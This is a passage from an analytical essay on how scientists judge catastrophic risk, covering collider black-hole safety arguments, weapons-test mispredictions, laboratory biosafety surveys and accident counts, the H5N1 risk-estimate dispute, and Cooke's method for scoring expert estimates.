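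Black holes present the same difficulty as strangelets. One made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass through the Earth, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore made a series of arguments, each of which assumes that the previous ones have failed.

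If two particles can combine to make a black hole, quantum theory implies that the black hole can decay back into ordinary particles, which should take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. This reasoning doesn't depend on the details of Hawking's calculation.

Even if black holes were stable, most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them have one. Matter slows charged objects down, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped any charged black holes that cosmic rays made. Both have survived, so stable charged black holes must be either harmless or impossible to make at these energies.

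If black holes are both stable and neutral, the danger depends on how quickly they grow. Their growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to the ordinary one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to do any harm.

**Dense stars.** If the distance is greater than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would consume white dwarfs within tens of millions of years. White dwarfs are burnt-out stars that pack the mass of the Sun into the size of the Earth, which makes them dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so such black holes can't exist. The slow-growth argument covers distances up to 20 nanometres, so the two arguments together cover every possible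 distance.

The white dwarf argument also assumes that enough cosmic rays reach the star's surface despite the magnetic fields that deflect them, and that astronomers are right about the star's mass and age. Giddings and Mangano chose white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields and assumed that black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in stars. They made a similar argument from neutron stars, which are even denser, but did not treat every part of it as certain. One version relied on a stream of cosmic neutrinos that no experiment had yet been sensitive enough to measure.

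Before the LHC's collisions began, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that this work did not rule out a disaster. Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but, according to Johnson, not all of them. Ellis and colleagues still expected any black hole to evaporate before it reached the detector walls, though they had added arguments that would hold even if it didn't. Johnson's claim that CERN had stopped relying on Hawking radiation therefore goes too far.

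### Why several arguments are better than one

If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are unsound is 1 in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single mistake that undermines all of them, the chance that all three are unsound is at least 1 in 1,000. Adding a fourth argument that shares the mistake wouldn't reduce that minimum.

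The arguments about decay and charge are related in a way that strengthens the case. A black hole could lose its charge by a process much like Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about the radiation, they are probably wrong about this process too, so stable black holes would stay charged and the Earth would already have stopped many of them. All the arguments could fail only if black holes lost their charge but did not emit Hawking radiation, even though the two processes are closely related. But the same two people developed the whole case, so a misunderstanding of theirs could affect several parts of it.

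Ord and colleagues praised the layered approach but did not think it should settle the question. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With a population of 6.5 billion, the risk of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound case would have to be below about 1 in 650. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

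Whether 1 in 650 is far too high depends on how the safety case fails. A physicist could argue that it is, because a disaster would still require extra dimensions, stable black holes, no electric charge and rapid growth. But the safety case is largely an argument that these things are unlikely or impossible, so someone who assumes it has failed can't reuse all of it. An error in the age of one white dwarf would leave nearly everything else in place, while a basic misunderstanding of gravity might not. The physicist therefore needs to defend an estimate of how likely a disaster would be if the safety case failed, which the formula requires but doesn't provide.

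A more powerful collider would need a new analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) carried one out in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's collision energy. They again used white dwarfs and neutron stars, and ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge.

### What years of safe operation show

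RHIC and the LHC have both run for years without causing a catastrophe. As with the shuttle's first 24 flights, this record is weak evidence that the earlier reasoning was sound. If someone thought RHIC was equally likely to carry no risk of catastrophe or a 1 in 10,000 risk over its lifetime, a lifetime of safe operation should raise her confidence that there was no risk from 50% to only 50.0025%.

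The harm might also come late, because a strangelet or black hole could stay inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed it. A lack of harm so far therefore doesn't prove that the collisions are safe. Yet Johnson reports that when he asked about upgrades to RHIC, Brookhaven physicists replied that the programme was safe because past collisions had caused "no issue".

Treating survival as evidence is also a problem, because nobody would be alive to record the opposite result. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this affects the argument from cosmic rays too. If collisions often destroyed planets, people on the remaining planets would still see a long history of survival. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues cite the survival bias as a flaw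 that the experts had missed. The argument's conclusion still held after the correction, which is a reason not to assume that disaster becomes likely when an argument fails. Evidence from white dwarfs largely avoids the problem, since people could watch a distant one explode and live to report it.

The experiments' results are better evidence of safety than the fact that humanity has survived them, because they test some of the assumptions in the safety arguments and any contradiction would have been visible. Kent had questioned whether iron nuclei hitting the Moon were a fair substitute for gold nuclei in RHIC. Physicists later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and Ellis and colleagues report that the results followed the same pattern as those from gold. They also report that the debris from gold collisions was far too hot for strangelets to hold together easily, and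 compare making one to making an ice cube in a furnace.

### Two weapons tests

Nuclear weapons scientists faced the same kind of question before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when they considered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction in the air or the oceans and destroy all life. Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen in the air to sustain such a reaction. Kent considers their case convincing. The three scientists acknowledged that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

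Their analysis gave no probability, but in 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported one from a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had approved the Chicago reactor. She wrote that Compton had decided to stop the bomb test if the chance of destroying the world was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent could find nothing in the analysis that would produce such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the wartime project, who thought that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large". Three in a million might have been a sensible allowance for an undetected mistake in the analysis, but there is no sign that Compton meant it that way.

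Scientists at the same laboratory expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands in March 1954, to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the relevant physics but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

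The designers were leading experts who knew a mistake could kill people, so neither skill nor high stakes guarantees that a model is complete. A safety argument with a margin of a million would still hold after an error of this size, a factor of two to four. But a missing reaction can also determine whether something happens at all, and then a wide margin in a calculation that omits the reaction gives no protection.

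We can't tell from one failed prediction how often the designers were wrong, but the United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests. Anyone with access to the predicted and measured yields could count the errors and see whether the designers more often underestimated or overestimated the yield.

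## Scientists' judgement of laboratory biology

Laboratory workers sometimes catch the diseases they study, so biologists, unlike collider physicists, have a record of accidents to learn from. Researchers have also surveyed life scientists about how they see the dangers of their own work, but none of these surveys compares a laboratory's estimate of its risk with its later accidents.

### A survey at one university

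In *Unmet Expectations* (2025), Greene, Relman and Palmer analysed answers from 127 people at a leading American university who altered DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They asked about three dangers: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of a laboratory's materials, and the release of information that could help someone cause harm. To keep the survey short, they randomly gave each participant one of four versions. Thirty-five people answered questions about accidents, 37 answered the same questions about misuse, and 33 about information. The other 22 answered different questions, such as which possible targets of harm they had ever thought about.

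Participants rated how much harm could come from their own laboratory if they were not careful. Of 91 answers, 71 were "no harm at all" or "a small amount of harm". The higher ratings mostly concerned misuse and information.

The low ratings may well be right. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with level 4 for the most dangerous pathogens. Of the 102 participants who gave their laboratory's level, 98 worked below level 3 and none at level 4. Someone who works only with harmless microbes is correct to say that an accident would do little damage.

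The ratings would be more reassuring if the participants had thought more about the question. Greene and colleagues asked participants how often they considered the danger in their own laboratory, and how often a typical scientist in their research community should. The table shows how many considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should.

| Danger | Faculty | Postdocs, students and staff |
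|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Release of information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

In total, 17 of 84 met their own standard. Among non-faculty respondents, the most common answer about misuse and information was that they had never considered the danger. The groups are so small that one additional careful professor would have doubled the faculty's score on misuse. A scientist in a low-risk laboratory may also have good reason to think about danger less often than a typical colleague should.

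A scientist who has never considered possible misuse of her results does not necessarily underestimate the risk, but her low rating of it is weak evidence that the results couldn't be misused. Misuse of information is also easy to overlook, because it need not involve a dangerous pathogen. Greene and colleagues give the example of computer models of how viruses work. About 70% of participants had received training on accidents, compared with 13% on misuse and 7% on the release of information.

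Most participants either thought their laboratories handled these dangers well or were neutral, but almost all thought life scientists could do more. Only seven believed that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider risks. About half of the people invited responded, and Greene and colleagues suspect that those who did not cared less about the subject.

### Who should judge

The Swiss Academy of Sciences held a series of discussions on the misuse of biology, hoping to write a code of conduct. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, report that 46 scientists took part, about a quarter of them from virology or bacteriology. Most thought life scientists were best placed to judge the risks of their own work, because this takes expert knowledge. They doubted the value of national regulations, and a majority doubted the value of a voluntary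 code. The academy published an information brochure instead of a code.

The same scientists said that, outside a few fields, their colleagues knew little about the potential for misuse. Both opinions can be true, since people may have the knowledge to judge a risk but never use it. But the second opinion weakens the case for leaving scientists to judge the risks.

Most participants thought misuse was very unlikely, partly because the tools had existed for years and only one large attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, had come from research. As with the shuttle's early flights, a short record with few disasters can't show that a disaster is very unlikely. Participants also argued, more convincingly, that terrorists could get pathogens from nature more easily than they could make new ones.

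Even a separate safety officer may depend on the scientist's judgement. O'Brochta, Tonui and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Sectional Survey of Biosafety Professionals Regarding Genetically Modified Insects*, questioned 76 safety professionals with experience of institutions that kept insects. About 80% relied on the lead scientist's advice when deciding how securely to contain the insects. Most also used written guidelines, but only 46% thought the guidance on genetically modified insects was adequate.

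### Feeling safe

In a larger international survey of about 2,400 scientists, 86% said their laboratories were safe places to work, but just under half had been injured there. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, reprinted from *Nature* in 2013, presents this as a possible false sense of security.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because most of the injuries were minor, such as cuts and needle pricks. If 5% of scientists had a minor injury each year, and everyone ran the same risk, about 46% would have had at least one after 12 years. A scientist who has cut a finger once in 12 years can reasonably call her laboratory safe. Still, 30% of respondents had seen an injury that needed medical attention, and only 60% had received training on the specific hazards they worked with.

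In the survey, about 40% of junior scientists said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26% of senior scientists. More than a quarter of the juniors had suffered an injury they hadn't reported to their supervisor. A laboratory head who judges safety by the reports she receives will therefore tend to think her laboratory is safer than it is, even if she doesn't want to play down the danger. The survey did not use a random sample, so these percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

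### Infections and escapes

Official figures on laboratory accidents can sound alarming or reassuring depending on whether they count releases or illnesses. American laboratories report any "release" of the pathogens and toxins on a government list of dangerous agents. In the official figures in Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses Violations at US Labs*, a release is any exposure of staff or any material that gets past the primary barriers of the containment area, so the term covers more than escapes from the laboratory. In 2018 there were 193 reports of releases and no illnesses. In 2020 there were 158 reports and one illness, in a worker (USDA, 2022).

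Infections are much rarer than releases. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, cite 639 reports of releases in the United States from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which caused a death or spread to anyone else.

To count laboratory accidents worldwide, researchers have to rely on published reports. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. It left out exposures that caused no infection. Half of the infections came from one type of salmonella, and 109 of those were from a single American outbreak among students and laboratory employees. The United States accounted for 238 infections, which may reflect how often Americans publish their accidents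 more than how careful they are. A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), covered three more years and found 712 infections. Three extra years can hardly explain so large an increase, so the earlier total was probably far from complete.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events. It concentrates on the most dangerous pathogens and includes weapons programmes and deliberate attacks. A review of medical papers from 2019 had found only three of these events.

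Manheim and Lewis's list includes a 2004 escape of the SARS virus from a Beijing laboratory, which infected people outside and killed one researcher's mother. Accounts differ even for this well-known case. Manheim and Lewis list two infected researchers at a level 2 laboratory, while *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review, counts four cases from a level 3 laboratory.

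### Why there is no reliable accident rate

To calculate an accident rate, researchers need to know how many accidents happened and how much work people did, but they don't have good figures for either.

Many infections go unnoticed because some cause no symptoms and laboratories rarely test staff who feel well. When workers notice an accident, they may keep quiet for fear of blame. Manheim and Lewis point out that laboratories can lose funding and governments can be embarrassed after an accident. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* reports that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

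Nobody knows how many level 3 laboratories there are. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, say only that there are at least thousands. Without a total, even complete reports are hard to interpret. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, describe nine incidents and note that most of the people infected were highly educated and experienced. If 80% of all laboratory staff were experienced and experience made no difference to the risk of infection, about seven of nine infections would still involve experienced people.

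A lack of known infections proves little about the risk of laboratory work, as a case involving influenza shows. In 2004 and 2005, more than 6,000 laboratories received samples of H2N2, a strain that no longer circulated among people, as part of a diagnostic trial. Manheim and Lewis list no infections from it. A German study of exposed workers, *Laboratory Exposure to Influenza A H2N2, Germany, 2004–2005*, also found none, but it included few people and concluded that the risk of catching influenza in a laboratory "is unknown".

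### The influenza dispute

The lack of a reliable rate became important in a dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu. The virus has killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but does not spread easily between people. In 2012, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka published experiments that made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in influenza research. The teams hoped to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident could start one.

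In 2014, the US government paused new funding for such work. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and made a rough estimate of the danger (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*). They multiplied four quantities:

- **Infection.** American records showed four infections in level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
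- **Spread.** Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. A more detailed simulation by Merler and colleagues gave 10% to 20%.
- **Attack rate.** Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion.
- **Fatality.** The virus might kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate the chance of starting a pandemic at roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, and the expected death toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory per year.

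They wrote that such a pandemic would kill at least 2 million people, but their lowest inputs give about 17 million (24% of 7 billion, multiplied by 1%). The 2 million is probably a slip, because an expected toll of about 2,000 fits only the larger number. The slip did not affect their conclusion, but later work repeated it, including a summary quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis.

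A second set of records gave a much higher infection rate. Staff at the laboratories of a US government institute had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. The first set gives a rate of 0.006% per person with access to a laboratory. Much of this more than hundredfold difference may arise because many people with access spend little time inside, but a gap this large still leaves the baseline infection rate uncertain.

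### Where the numbers part

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American records and reached a very different answer. He concluded that at his own facility, which ten people could enter, an infection would spread to someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years.

The two estimates per laboratory per year differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks down this difference by the steps that produce it.

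| Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (fewer than one, instead of four) | 4 |
| Counts ten people instead of the average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 |
| Allows for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Assumes vaccination prevents 65% of infections | 3 |
| Assumes prompt antiviral drugs prevent 80% of the rest | 5 |
| Assumes vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 |
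| Assumes quarantine reduces contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 |
| Assumes the virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 |

Three of the eight changes are round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, which together account for a factor of 100,000. The other five account for a factor of only about 400. If Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted only those five, their estimate would fall to between about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 300,000 per laboratory per year, which is still about 100,000 times Fouchier's.

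Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how much his laboratory's special precautions helped, and assumed "at least a factor of 10". In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called this arbitrary but agreed that an impartial assessment should give some credit for the precautions. They thought drugs and vaccination might reduce the amount of virus an infected worker gives off by a factor of five to eight, rather than 100.

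They also objected to the first row of the table. Even if laboratories had no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3/2,044, or 0.15%, which is almost the rate they had used. Laboratories in other countries had recorded such infections. The American workers in the records often already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier had partly counted those benefits twice.

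The most serious weakness is that several of Fouchier's safeguards, including drugs and quarantine, work only if someone notices the exposure. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Even if drugs and quarantine stopped every other infection from spreading, they could reduce the risk of an outbreak only tenfold. Fouchier multiplied the benefits of each safeguard, which is valid only if they fail independently.

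A laboratory's safeguards can also fail together when the accident happens somewhere else, because its sealed cabinets and staff vaccinations don't protect people in another building. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, infectious material left high-containment laboratories because staff wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know that it contained a dangerous influenza virus.

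As with the collider calculations, the chance that the reasoning is wrong matters more than the tiny figure it produces. If a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's calculation is badly mistaken and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

The two sides also disagreed about how deadly an escaped virus would be. Fouchier thought a death rate of 60% was too high, because doctors miss mild cases, and noted that no ferrets had died after catching the altered virus through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there had been only six such ferrets, so the true death rate could be as high as 46%. This disagreement affects the expected number of deaths but not the gap of 40 million, which concerns only the chance of an outbreak.

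### Later estimates

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later made a much more detailed assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. This range covers all such laboratories in the country, so comparing it with the earlier estimates for single laboratories depends on how many there are. If there were ten, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply a yearly risk of 0.1% to 1%, which is 10 to 50 times higher than Gryphon's. Fouchier's estimate would imply a risk more than 60,000 times lower than Gryphon's lowest figure. Gryphon's assessment therefore suggests that Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate was too high and Fouchier's was far too low.

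Cohen and colleagues also report Lynn Klotz's estimate that the 14 laboratories then doing such work together had a 2.5% chance of causing a pandemic over five years. That is about 0.04% per laboratory per year, which is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Klotz's estimate is less independent than Gryphon's, because Klotz had co-written one of the earlier estimates that Fouchier was disputing.

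Cohen and colleagues also simulated what happens after a worker catches a virus like the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, the infection led to at least 50 cases in 42% of simulations. Testing workers five times a week and isolating infected ones within about a day reduced this to 12%, a factor of 3.5. The model doesn't include Fouchier's plan, in which quarantine starts as soon as staff know of an exposure, but its results suggest that a factor of 100 is optimistic when nobody notices the exposure.

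None of these estimates has been confirmed by events. No laboratory doing this work is known to have caused a pandemic, but even the highest of the disputed rates would make one unlikely within a few years. Some scientists suspect that the 1977 influenza epidemic came from research or a vaccine trial, but, as Fouchier says, nobody knows what happened.

### Estimates that match positions

Each side's risk estimate supported the outcome it wanted. Fouchier, who did the research and declared grants for it and a related patent, concluded that the risk was negligible. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the work to stop until someone had assessed it properly, and they concluded that the risk was exceptionally high. They had no experiments to protect, but they had taken a public position. This doesn't prove that either side was biased, because each may have based its position on its estimate.

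Lipsitch and Inglesby treated doubtful inputs differently from Fouchier. They listed five reasons why their estimate might be too high and three why it might be too low. All of Fouchier's changes lowered the estimated risk. He acknowledged one problem whose correction would raise it: the 2,044 laboratory-years include work at biosafety levels 2 and 4 as well as level 3. Neither he nor Lipsitch and Inglesby corrected for this, because the separate figures were not public. Fouchier nevertheless called his estimate conservative.

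The use of ferrets posed a further difficulty for both sides, because the experiments were more informative but also more dangerous if the altered virus would spread well among people. Fouchier had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but in 2015 he argued that it was adapted to ferrets and unlikely to spread as well among humans. He still thought the research would help to predict pandemics.

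Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus might spread among humans when they estimated the risk, but stressed how poorly ferrets predict human pandemics when they discussed the benefits. They defended this by supposing that a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to people and nobody knew which. The risk would then fall only to a quarter of their estimate, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. This defence works if false warnings do a lot of harm, but a warning that is right a quarter of the time could still be very useful if preparing for a pandemic is a small burden compared with suffering one.

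Later evidence gives each side some support. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, compared 240 estimates of how well influenza viruses spread and found that results in ferrets explained 66% of the variation among humans. A virus that spreads among ferrets is therefore a reason for concern, but about a third of the variation among humans remains unexplained.

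## Scoring and correcting expert estimates

An analyst who doubts a scientist's estimate can test the scientist on questions with known answers, or adjust the estimate based on the errors people made in similar cases, rather than replace the scientist. These methods could reduce overprecision and optimism, but not moral hazard.

### Testing experts on known answers

Structured expert judgement is a formal procedure for eliciting, testing and combining experts' estimates. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a widely used form of it, which he called the classical model. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces such procedures to 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that experts' opinions differed greatly and had to ask whose to use.

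The panels in the Delft collection used this model. Experts answer target questions, which the client cares about, and calibration questions, whose answers the analyst can check. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example of a calibration question from a panel on food poisoning. The experts had to estimate how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive, and the correct answer was 200.

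For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which will contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if she is well calibrated.

Suppose she answers ten calibration questions, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true values fall in the four bins. The analyst compares these counts with the expected ones:

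T = 2 × Σ n ln(n / e)

Here n is the actual count in a bin, e is the expected count, and Σ means adding up the four bins.

| Bin | Expected count | Actual count | 2n ln(n / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.5 | 3 | 10.75 |
| From the 5% to the 50% point | 4.5 | 2 | −3.24 |
| From the 50% to the 95% point | 4.5 | 2 | −3.24 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.5 | 3 | 10.75 |

The total, T, is about 15. Statisticians call this a likelihood-ratio test because T measures how much better the actual counts fit some other set of probabilities than the set the expert stated. For a well-calibrated expert, T approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so such an expert would have about a 0.002 chance of getting a T of 15 or more through bad luck. This chance, the p-value, is the calibration score of the expert being tested. A score near 0 means the expert's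 stated probabilities are hard to reconcile with the results.

The score also falls if an expert's errors tend to be in the same direction. If all ten true values fell between her 50% and 95% points, each of her ranges would contain the answer, but she would score only about 0.001 because her middle estimate was too low every time. This matters for Johnson's claim because the score could reveal that a scientist regularly underestimates danger, even if her ranges were wide enough.

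Small differences in score mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, because the counts must be whole numbers. An expert with counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 scores 0.39, although just as many of her ranges contain the answer. The chi-squared curve is also a poor fit with only ten questions.

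### From scores to weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The analyst therefore also calculates an information score, which is higher when an expert concentrates her probability on fewer values. To calculate it, the analyst compares her probabilities with an even spread over a range slightly wider than the experts' answers span. For a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert whose three values are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose values are 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.21.

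The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by her average information score and weights the experts in proportion to the products. Suppose one expert scores 0.83 for calibration and 0.55 for information, and the expert in the table scores 0.002 and 1.21. The products are about 0.46 and 0.002, so the first expert gets more than 99% of the weight. An expert can't make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges, because calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores often differ by a factor of about three.

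Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the calibration questions.

The last step is to average the experts' probabilities. Averaging the ends of their ranges instead can be badly misleading. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be. Averaging the probabilities keeps both original ranges as possible answers. In the salmonella example, the average of the 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their combined probabilities was close to the true figure of 200.

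Combining experts' estimates removes much of their overprecision, even without weights, because disagreement among the experts widens the combined range. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 individual experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Fewer than 7% of the combined estimates from 74 panels scored that low, and a third of all the combined estimates gave every expert equal weight.

### Whether weighting helps

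The main test of the weights given to experts' estimates is whether they beat equal weighting. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. The weighted estimates did better in 32 of them, but this was an easy test because the weights were based on the same questions used to test them.

For a harder test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. For a study with ten questions, they used eight to set the weights and two to test them, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. In a larger set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting did better in 42.

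Both counts use an index that multiplies calibration by information, and weighting improved only the information score. In the 49 studies, the weighted estimates had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the test questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues think this loss is modest, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5 and the weighted estimates were considerably more informative. Many clients would accept lower calibration in exchange for more informative estimates, but a client worried mainly that scientists' margins of error are too narrow might prefer equal weights.

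Cooke was testing his own method, and other researchers got weaker results. Robert Clemen found that performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These researchers removed one question at a time and predicted its answer from the others. Cooke objects that this is biased against performance weighting, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong, and the analyst then uses those weights to predict its answer. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how much the bias affected the results.

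Colson and Cooke found that the weights had a much smaller advantage when even the best expert on a panel was poorly calibrated. If everyone in a small research field is overconfident in the same way, the method can only pick the least overconfident of them.

The studies covered volcanoes, melting ice sheets, fire safety and bioterror agents, among other subjects. The experts mostly judged hazards they studied rather than ones they created, so the results don't show whether the weights would correct estimates from scientists who have a stake in the answer.

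### Three objections

Experts' weights can change a lot with the choice of calibration questions. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, tested three specialists in motor neurone disease with ten such questions. The first specialist got no weight, and the other two got 52% and 48%. Four of the questions asked for a number of people out of 100,000 instead of a percentage, and the first specialist had answered those very differently from the other two. Without those four questions, the weights would have been 45%, 26% and 29%.

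Experts' weights can be just as unstable in larger panels. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%. More questions would help, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, but experts get tired. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

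**Improper scoring.** A scoring rule is "proper" if an expert expects her best score when she states what she really believes. Critics point out that the calibration score isn't proper. If an expert knows all ten answers and gives honest ranges, none of them will miss, and her calibration score will be at most 0.55. She can raise it to 0.83 by deliberately setting one range too high and another too low.

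Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, replies that the combined score, including the cut-off, is proper in the long run. That is a limited defence when a panel answers ten questions, though an expert would need to know a lot about the answers to gain from cheating.

**Dependence between questions.** The calculation treats every question as a separate test, but one surprise can make many answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) examines a panel on political violence that had answered 21 calibration questions. Eight of them asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If 2016 was unusually violent everywhere, an expert who failed to foresee this would get all eight wrong for the same reason.

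Calleo estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three such studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The estimates vary with how he modelled the dependence between questions, and ranged from 8 to 15 for the political violence panel. Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in his model, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

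Well-calibrated experts should score below 0.05 about 5% of the time. In simulations with strong dependence, they did so 14% of the time with ten questions and 68% of the time with 100.

Dependence between questions weakens some of the evidence that experts are overconfident. Across 45 published studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05. If dependence had halved the effective number of questions in every study, the figure would be about 53%. Calleo could estimate the dependence in only three of the studies, so nobody knows the right correction for the rest. Even so, far fewer than 53% of well-calibrated experts would score below 0.05. In the political violence study, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 before the correction, which brought only one of them close to 0.05.

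In Calleo's simulations, correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected scores are too low for every expert, but they are still lowest for the worst ones. An analyst can therefore use them to weight the experts on a panel, but should be careful about concluding from a low score that a particular scientist is overconfident.

### Starting from similar projects

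Planners can correct for the planning fallacy with reference-class forecasting, which uses the record of similar projects and doesn't require them to predict what will go wrong. They work out how far the costs of finished projects of the same kind exceeded the estimates, then raise the new estimate by an amount that would have covered most of those overruns.

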